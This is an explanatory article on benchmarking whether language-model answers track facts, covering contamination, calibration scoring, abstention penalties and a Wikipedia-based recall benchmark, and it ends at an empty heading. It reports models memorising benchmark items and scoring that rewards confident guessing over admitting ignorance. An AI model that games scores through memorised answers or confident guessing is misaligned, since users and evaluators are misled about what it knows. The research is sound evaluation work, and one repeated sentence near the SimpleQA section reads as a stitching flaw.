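# Measuring whether language model outputs track reality, beyond questions with well-known answers

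## What it means for outputs to track the world, and why familiar questions test it poorly

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text. A model's outputs track the world if, across many questions, its answers would have been different had the facts been different. Most published tests of factual accuracy use questions whose answers anyone can look up, and those answers may have been in the model's training data. Researchers who want to measure tracking have therefore turned to obscure records, future events, unpublished experiments, unsolved problems, and whether a model's answers agree with one another.

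### How a model learns and how a benchmark marks it

Developers make a language model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a very large body of text. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the network is good at continuing text. Because many continuations depend on facts, the parameters also come to encode much factual information. In later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

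During the main stage of training, nothing checks sentences against the world. The model's only evidence is the text, which includes novels, jokes and mistakes as well as encyclopaedias.

A model's training data also has a cutoff, the date after which no text was added. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives March 2026 as the cutoff for one recent model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose cutoff is September 2023. When a user in late 2024 asks about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, which was right at the cutoff but wrong by the time of the question. Many products get around the cutoff by searching the web, so testers who are interested in the model itself usually turn search off.

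A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually with an answer key. The tester puts each question to the model, compares the output with the key and reports the share of correct answers. Multiple-choice answers need only a mechanical comparison. For free text, the tester commonly uses a judge model, which is another language model that checks whether the answer agrees with the key.

### Four ways to be right about a river

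A model that correctly answers "the Danube" to the benchmark question "Which river flows through Budapest?" may have reached that answer in several ways. It may have recalled it, since the sentence "Budapest lies on the Danube" must occur many thousands of times in its training text. It may have inferred it from two texts, one placing the Hungarian parliament on the bank of the Danube and another placing the parliament in Budapest. It may have used a shortcut, a cue that yields right answers on a test without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that answers "the Danube" whenever a question mentions a river and a Central European capital will be right about Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest. Or it may have been right by luck, since models usually pick their words with some randomness, and a model that gives three rivers similar probabilities will sometimes pick the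 right one.

Each of the four routes earns one point. Asking the question ten times would reveal most lucky guesses, and asking about Prague, which lies on the Vltava, would reveal the shortcut. Recall and inference are harder to tell apart. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tried to separate them using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could reproduce it in a context like the original article. They then asked for the fact in several wordings and in both directions (what is A? which thing is B?), with and without letting the model reason first.

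Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly and 11–12% even when they could reason first. In models built to reason, reasoning first recovered roughly 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model had missed, compared with 5–15% of the facts it had not encoded. The strongest models' correct answers about Wikipedia facts are therefore largely recall. However, the method does not fully separate the ways a model can reach a correct answer, because it groups multi-step reasoning with educated guesses in the category for facts a model gets right without having encoded them. Asking ten questions per fact does not separate these two, so asking only one cannot.

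### What tracking requires

The definition of tracking comes from a theory of knowledge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, but it fails this condition because she would have believed the same thing ten minutes later, when it would have been false.

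It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but the condition can be applied to their answers instead. It then requires that the model would have answered differently if the fact had been different. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean changing the fact, waiting for reference works to reflect the change, and training the model again.

What she can do is use the variety that the world already has. She asks the same question about two hundred cities, or about one town's mayor in 1950, 1980 and 2010, so that the right answer changes from case to case while the form of the question stays put. For any answer *x*, two rates then matter:

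- how often the model answers *x* when *x* is right, written P(answer *x* | *x* is right);
- how often it answers *x* when *x* is wrong, written P(answer *x* | *x* is wrong).

A model tracks the facts to the extent that P(answer *x* | *x* is right) is high and P(answer *x* | *x* is wrong) is low. Suppose a model always answers "the Danube" when asked which river a city stands on. It would get full marks on a list made up of Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest, but it does not track the facts at all, because both probabilities are 100% when *x* is the Danube. Testers cannot move Budapest to see whether the model's answer changes, so they ask about other cities instead. This is a good substitute only if they have not chosen the cities in a way that favours some shortcut.

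Simple recall can satisfy Nozick's condition. If Budapest stood on the Vistula, people would have written that it did, and a model trained on their writing would now answer "the Vistula". The memorised answer therefore depends on the world, through the geographers who looked. This dependence holds wherever people have already checked and published the answer, so a test made only of such questions gives no information about how the model handles questions where they haven't. Such a test also cannot distinguish a model whose answers depend on the world from one whose answers depend on the answer key. A model trained on an answer key that contains a mistake will repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

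Tracking the world is different from truthfulness, faithfulness and understanding. Truthfulness means saying what one believes. A person who sincerely repeats an old wives' tale is truthful but does not track the world, while a spy who knows the facts and lies about them tracks it but is not truthful. Faithfulness means agreeing with a document the user has supplied. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The faithful answer is "Mars", and "Paris" is unfaithful although it is true. Tracking also does not require understanding, since a barometer tracks air pressure but understands nothing. That distinction holds whatever one concludes in the debate over whether language models understand what they say.

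### What happens to a fixed set of questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. When developers collect web text in bulk, they take in the benchmark's own files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems with worked solutions. The question-and-answer collections used in later training contain questions very similar to the test items. Some developers also deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard rankings.

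Removing test questions from the training text does not go far enough, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and old discussions can still point to the answers after every exact copy is gone. People also copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after release. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that this copying can undermine even benchmarks with restricted access.

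Researchers have shown experimentally that training on test items raises scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deliberately add test items to the training text and measure the gain. In one of these, Yao and colleagues inserted pairs of sentences and their translations into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models' translation scores were well above their real ability, and the overestimate was larger for the bigger model and for languages with little text.

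The clearest evidence about recent commercial models comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects, each paired with a human programmer's fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to fifteen turns per task. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the task's text and the exact code change. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

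One way to check whether a model has memorized a test question is to hide a part that can't be worked out from the rest and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three guessed the hidden part correctly far more often for established benchmarks than for newly generated questions. They also guessed correctly on some of the new questions, probably from patterns in how the options were worded, so a correct guess suggests memorization but doesn't prove it.

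The other common problem is saturation, where scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes one model from another. Both happened to TruthfulQA. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model at the time gave true answers to 58%, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models generally did worst. This makes sense for a program that imitates text, since a better imitator also reproduces popular errors better. The result was informative about tracking because it showed that, on these questions, the outputs followed what people commonly say at the expense of what is true.

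By 2025 the set had lost most of its usefulness. Bang and colleagues report that it is saturated because it has entered training data, and that some answers in its key are wrong. For example, the key lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the benchmark came out. A model would therefore have to get some facts wrong to earn a perfect score. When Bang and colleagues reviewed one large model's errors, they found that the standard multiple-choice scoring had marked down more than 200 answers, about a quarter of the test, that may have been factually correct.

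*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), one paid contributor wrote each question, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. Most questions also had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The final set has 4,326 questions, an estimated 3% of them faulty, and GPT-4o scored below 40% on it.

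That score can't be read as the share of facts GPT-4o knew in any particular domain, because the designers chose questions that certain models found difficult and the contributors favored certain topics and kinds of question. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and that about a third of all the questions asked for a date. Their cleaned-up version keeps 1,000 questions and again favors those that leading models got wrong. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call the general problem availability bias: a benchmark covers only what its makers thought to ask, so a model may know a great deal that its score doesn't reflect, and a high score does not imply broad knowledge. I think this is a bigger worry than contamination, if only because keeping the questions secret does not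 fix it.

Of all these weaknesses it is the hardest to cure, since keeping the questions secret does nothing about it.

Scores on these sets have climbed. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a leaderboard that collects results from elsewhere, listed Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74% and GPT-5 at 51% on the original SimpleQA. Comparisons between models need care because scores differ partly with how willing each model is to guess. In runs by the research group Epoch AI, published on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess and retired its older scores. It also suspects that the training data for one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct,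 included the questions.

### Where else a check can come from

A tester who avoids questions with well-known answers still needs a way to judge the model's responses. Some questions have no right answer, such as the nonsense questions that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put to GPT-3, and the model should object to these or decline to answer. For other questions, there are five possible sources for checking the answer.

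| Source of the check | What the tester does | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Looks up an entry that few people have written about | Is a randomly chosen point on the globe land or water? | The record may be in the training text, or may be wrong |
| Later events | Waits for the outcome | Will a certain bill become law by 30 June? | News from after the forecast date may reach the model |
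| New experiments | Runs the experiment, or uses results that nobody had published before the training cutoff | Which of two leaflets will persuade more readers? | Similar older studies may give the result away, or the result may not replicate |
| Verification of a proposed solution | Checks the solution itself, by computer or with experts | Is this proof of an open conjecture valid? | Many important questions have no solution that anyone can check so cleanly |
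| Mutual consistency | Compares several answers from the same model | Do its probabilities for an event and for the opposite add up to 100%? | Answers can agree with each other and all be false |

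## How to score answers, including stated confidence and refusals to answer

The simplest score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It ignores how confident the model was in each answer, and it usually counts "I don't know" as a mistake. Both problems matter when measuring how well a model's outputs track reality. If two models are both right 70% of the time, but only one is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, that one is a much better guide to the facts.

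### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works on any model, including commercial ones that give access only to their text output. But the model generates the number as text, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it changes with the wording of the request. A bad number may mean that the model has no usable signal of its own uncertainty, or that it has one but expresses it badly. Some models also favour a few values. On four-option questions, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found that almost all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidences were near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

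A tester with access to the probability of each token in a model's answer can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so testers often take the *T*-th root of this product for an answer of *T* tokens. The probability of a single wording can also understate the model's confidence in an answer, because the model may split its probability between equivalent wordings such as "Danube" and "the River Danube".

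Later training distorts these probabilities further. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct after the main stage of training, but matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models also assign more confidence to an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

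The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because he was born in autumn. Disagreement like this shows that the model is guessing, but agreement proves little, because a model can make much the same mistake every time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten runs, though the correct answer is 1. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

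A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that it is "well calibrated" means little unless the reader knows how its confidences were obtained.

### The Brier score and its parts

Glenn Brier introduced the usual score for probabilities in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

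Exaggeration does not pay under this score. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She controls only the first term on the right, and it is smallest when she says exactly *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Over many forecasts the score splits in a similar way. Group the *N* forecasts by stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts at probability *p*ₖ, of which a fraction *o*ₖ come true, and *ō* is the fraction of all events that happen. Then

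Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The first sum is the calibration error, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster stated and how often the events happened. The second is resolution, which is large when she sorts events into groups that turn out differently. Higher resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better. The last term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which she can't affect.

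Suppose that 400 of 1,000 events happen. Forecaster A says 0.4 every time. She is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and her score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Forecaster B says 0.8 for 400 events, of which 320 happen, and 0.133 for the other 600, of which 80 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he separates likely events from unlikely ones. Forecaster C sorts the events as B does but says 1 instead of 0.8 and 0 instead of 0.133.

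| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.160 |

C scores much better than A despite being badly overconfident. Resolution is the part of the score that matters for tracking reality, since A's forecasts would have been the same whichever 400 events had happened. Calibration is also easier to fix. If C's certain forecasts come true 80% of the time, readers can treat them as 80% forecasts from then on, but relabelling A's forecasts can't make them informative about which events will happen.

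Two other common measures each cover part of this. Expected calibration error averages the gap between stated confidence and the observed frequency of right answers within bands of confidence. A gets a perfect score of zero on this measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the result depends on where the analyst draws the bands. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and it depends only on the ranking of the confidence values, not their size.

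OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resembled C in a test on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained.

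The model's stated chances of settling the 87 conjectures averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% throughout or the 0.093 for saying 10% throughout. Its ranking of the conjectures was still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide where to spend computing time. The model chose the list itself and left out everything it rated below 50%, so its low probabilities remain untested.

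### Baselines and the number of questions

A Brier score of 0.133 is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the events were. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, saying 5% every time scores 0.0475 without any knowledge of individual cases. Marking yes-or-no answers has the same problem, since someone who always answers "no" on that set is right 95% of the time. A score should therefore be reported with a baseline. One convenient measure is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes, which is 1 − 0.133/0.24, or 44%, for B and 0% for A. For future events, market prices are a much harder baseline to beat.

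ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested how well fifteen models rate their own answers. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on physical scenes, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Lower scores are better, and the baseline is 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25% confidence. Five models did worse than the baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best model score at 0.103.

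However, the event here is that the model's own answer is right, so the uncertainty term differs from model to model, and an accurate model gets a low score partly for being accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence by question removed a little over a quarter of the error. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence removed about half of the error. The two raw scores are almost equal. By this measure, the volunteer was clearly better at judging which answers to trust, although one person is a small sample.

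Sample size also limits the precision of the other scores. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its measured rate on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5, this is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and half a point for 10,000. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a model that scores 50% could easily have a true rate of 41% or 59% on the small test, and 49% or 51% on the large one. Two models that score 50% and 58% on separate sets of 100 questions may well be equally good. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers item by item usually reduces the error in the comparison.

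The standard error formula assumes that answers are independent. In the mathematics test, one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three, so the nine successes amount to fewer than nine independent ones. Grouping answers by confidence also leaves small samples. Only eight of the 87 conjectures had stated chances between 80% and 89%, and the three successes among them give a rate of 37.5% with a standard error of 17 points. Adding more questions does not correct for a faulty answer key or an unbalanced choice of topics.

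### What "I don't know" should earn

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Any guess with some chance of success raises the expected score, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with made-up facts.

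Kalai and colleagues call a plausible falsehood a hallucination and trace its origin to the main stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that its training text lacks. A standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, due to Alan Turing, is the share of facts that occur exactly once in it. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. The bound applies to a model that reproduces the probabilities of its training text. It does not make hallucination inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but they object that developers pick methods and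 models by scores that favor guessing over abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses SimpleQA results to show the effect of scoring by accuracy alone. On that benchmark, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, despite its much higher error rate.

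The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a wrong answer cost *L* points. Answering is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence *t*, solve *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1 point, a 75% threshold requires 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and a 90% threshold requires 9. Scoring wrong answers as zero and abstentions as *t* points creates the same incentives.

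Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. When they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% of questions correctly, overtaking o4-mini at 20.2%. They then tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its average from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all averaged below the zero they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

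The same experiment tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Without a stated rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who measures only accuracy would reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues concede that chatbot users rarely state a penalty, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

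A refusal does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the answer. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals on the book-wording questions were about copyright. They scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that decline the hardest questions.

### How current models do, and what the hallucination tests measure

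Developers publish little on any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked recent technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

The fullest public record of abstention comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions covering 42 professional and academic topics, with search turned off and an instruction to abstain when unsure. Their net score is 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would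 have come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In an earlier 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 57%, but its net score was only 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the revised question set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. When it launched the revision in October 2026, scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models, so there is little sign that contamination of the published questions raised scores.

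Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 with 79% accuracy, which by the published formula means it got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, so its lead comes more from knowledge than from abstaining. By contrast, two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, with more right answers, more wrong ones and a slightly lower net score.

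Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right. It is a poor measure by itself because a model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Calibration error is not an adequate replacement, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that always answers falsely and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly and states 0% has the worst possible error, even though it never makes anything up.

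Many hallucination tests measure faithfulness to a supplied document. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that these tests largely measure instruction following, because a model fails whether it invents a fact or adds a true one from its training. They also think short factual questions are of little use when a model can search the web, since GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the highest score possible given the benchmark's faulty questions.

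One test has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-ups generated by a second model. Outside programming, models must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge model fetches and reads the source. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but its hallucination rate was still about 30%. Often the cited work existed but did not contain the claim. The test counts a true statement with the wrong reference as a hallucination, so the 30% includes some citation errors as well as invented claims.

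## Broader question sets: random sampling and questions generated from maps and records

People chose the questions behind the scores in the last section, so those scores depend on what they thought was worth asking. A tester can avoid this by listing every case that could come up and drawing from the list at random. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. It might contain the titles of all English Wikipedia articles, the entries in a gazetteer, or the points of a grid laid over a map. The score on a few hundred randomly drawn cases estimates the score on the whole list, within the margin of error for a sample of that size, but it doesn't estimate the score on cases outside the list.

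### What population a score describes

What goes on the list matters as much as how items are drawn from it. GeoNames, a public database of place names, has 32,709 cities with more than 15,000 inhabitants. A tester who draws cities from it gives a town of 20,000 people the same chance as Tokyo. Drawing inhabitants and asking about the place where each of them lives would mostly produce questions about big cities, while drawing points on the globe would mostly produce questions about ocean. Testers using these three methods could all report "accuracy on world geography", and their figures could differ widely even if all were correct.

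*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) draws its questions from the cities in GeoNames, of which 37% are in Asia and 1% in Oceania, but sets quotas for each continent, including 25% for Asia, 20% for Africa and 5% for Oceania. The quotas provide enough questions from each continent to compare them, but the overall average then reflects the quotas rather than the real distribution of cities. A tester can correct this by weighting each continent's score by its real share of cities. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) also adjusts its sample, selecting places by income and population density because OpenStreetMap, a public map, and Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, cover rich and urban areas best.

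Popularity changes a score in the same way. Giordano and Razniewski sorted a random set of Wikipedia subjects by the number of statements Wikidata holds about each, as a rough measure of fame. Obscure subjects, with fewer than 20 statements, made up 62% of the set. Another 33% had 20 to 49, and the famous 5% had 50 or more. GPT-5.4 reproduced 24.2%, 28.5% and 38.7% of the reference facts about these groups. If every subject counts equally, its score is

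0.62 × 24.2 + 0.33 × 28.5 + 0.05 × 38.7 ≈ 26%.

Now suppose that users ask about the famous group 70% of the time, the middle group 20% and the obscure group 10%. Weighted by demand, the same model scores 35%. A company choosing a chatbot wants this figure, but the score on the obscure group alone is a better measure of whether outputs still track reality on subjects few people have written about.

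### BeQu: asking a model for everything it knows

Giordano and Razniewski dropped ready-made questions altogether. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model a name and asks for every fact it knows about it.

This work builds on two earlier projects. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long answer into single claims and checks each one against a collection of documents. It measures how many of the claims the documents support, but not how much the model left out. GPTKB (Hu et al.) asks a model for facts about one subject, then about each new name that appears in the answers, and keeps repeating this. One version contains 100 million statements about 6 million subjects and cost over $10,000 to produce. Hu and colleagues checked its accuracy only by looking up a small sample of the statements through web search.

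BeQu starts with random Wikipedia titles and keeps those whose article has at least 2,000 characters and whose subject has at least 10 Wikidata statements. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, then rates how informative the subject is, how clear its name is and how well it would serve as a test. Any rating below 3 out of 5 excludes the subject. Sampling continued until 10,000 subjects had passed. The population is therefore limited to Wikipedia subjects with a reasonably full article and a name that Llama 4 Scout rated as clear, which is much narrower than all the subjects a model might have information about.

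For each subject, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Llama 4 Scout extracted about 110 reference facts per subject from the article and from short snippets of the web pages. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jerome Messam, date of birth, 2 April 1985). The researchers prompted the tested model for facts in the same form. The prompt mentions 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for little-known ones, and includes an instruction to return an empty list if the model does not know the subject.

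A judge model, Gemma 4 26B, then marks the output in both directions:

- Precision is the share of the model's statements that the documents support. For each statement, a search program finds the ten most relevant passages, and the judge decides whether they support the statement, contradict it or leave it open.
- Recall is the share of the reference facts that follow from the model's list.

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low whenever either is low.

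The Donald L. Conner House, a listed building in the United States, shows why both directions matter. In a preliminary run, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five statements and omitted all three facts. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and Norman, Oklahoma, as the location, but the documents contradicted both claims.

The main comparison tested 20 models on 500 of the 10,000 subjects, with five runs per model. In each run, the judge marked 1,000 statements in each direction, sampled so that every subject counted equally no matter how much a model wrote about it.

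| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Statements per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 35% | 0.45 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 26% | 0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 25% | 0.39 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% | 25% | 0.34 | 37 |
| Grok 4.3 | 89% | 14% | 0.24 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 12% | 0.21 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 93% | 9% | 0.16 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28% | 6% | 0.09 | 16 |

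Of the other twelve models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored just below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Large 3 scored about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.31, GPT-OSS-120B 0.28, Qwen 3.5 27B and MiniMax M2.5 about 0.24, Gemma 3 27B 0.22, Gemma 3 12B 0.20 and Llama 4 Scout 0.12. Among the ten models with published sizes, F1 rose with the logarithm of parameter count (correlation 0.81).

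The recall column reflects a model's willingness to answer as well as what it knows. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at a low setting for reasoning effort, but for only 15 at a high setting. Its recall rose from 17% to 31%, probably mostly because it was more willing to answer. In a separate set sorted by topic, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 subjects of any other kind, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute to caution about people, perhaps from safety training. Scores also sometimes fell between releases of OpenAI's models. On 200 subjects, F1 was 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.17 for GPT-5, 0.42 for GPT-5.1 and 0.44 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have known so much less than GPT-5.1, and its precision was high, which suggests that its low score also came from answering less often.

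Recall also depends on how many documents the tester collects. For a sample of 100 subjects, 20 web pages contained on average 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of the information in 200 pages. A longer reference list would probably include more obscure facts and lower every model's recall. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures because every model is scored against the same list.

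Giordano and Razniewski also gave three models 100 names that they had made up, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. The right output is an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced statements about 22 of the names, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. DeepSeek V3.2 invented the most per accepted name, about 45 statements, against about 10 for GPT-5.4. Invented names are a useful addition to the random sample because a statement about one can't be true but missing from the documents. A few of the names are risky choices, though, such as "iPhone 19 Pro", which may well come to exist.

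### Unsupported statements and the judge's mistakes

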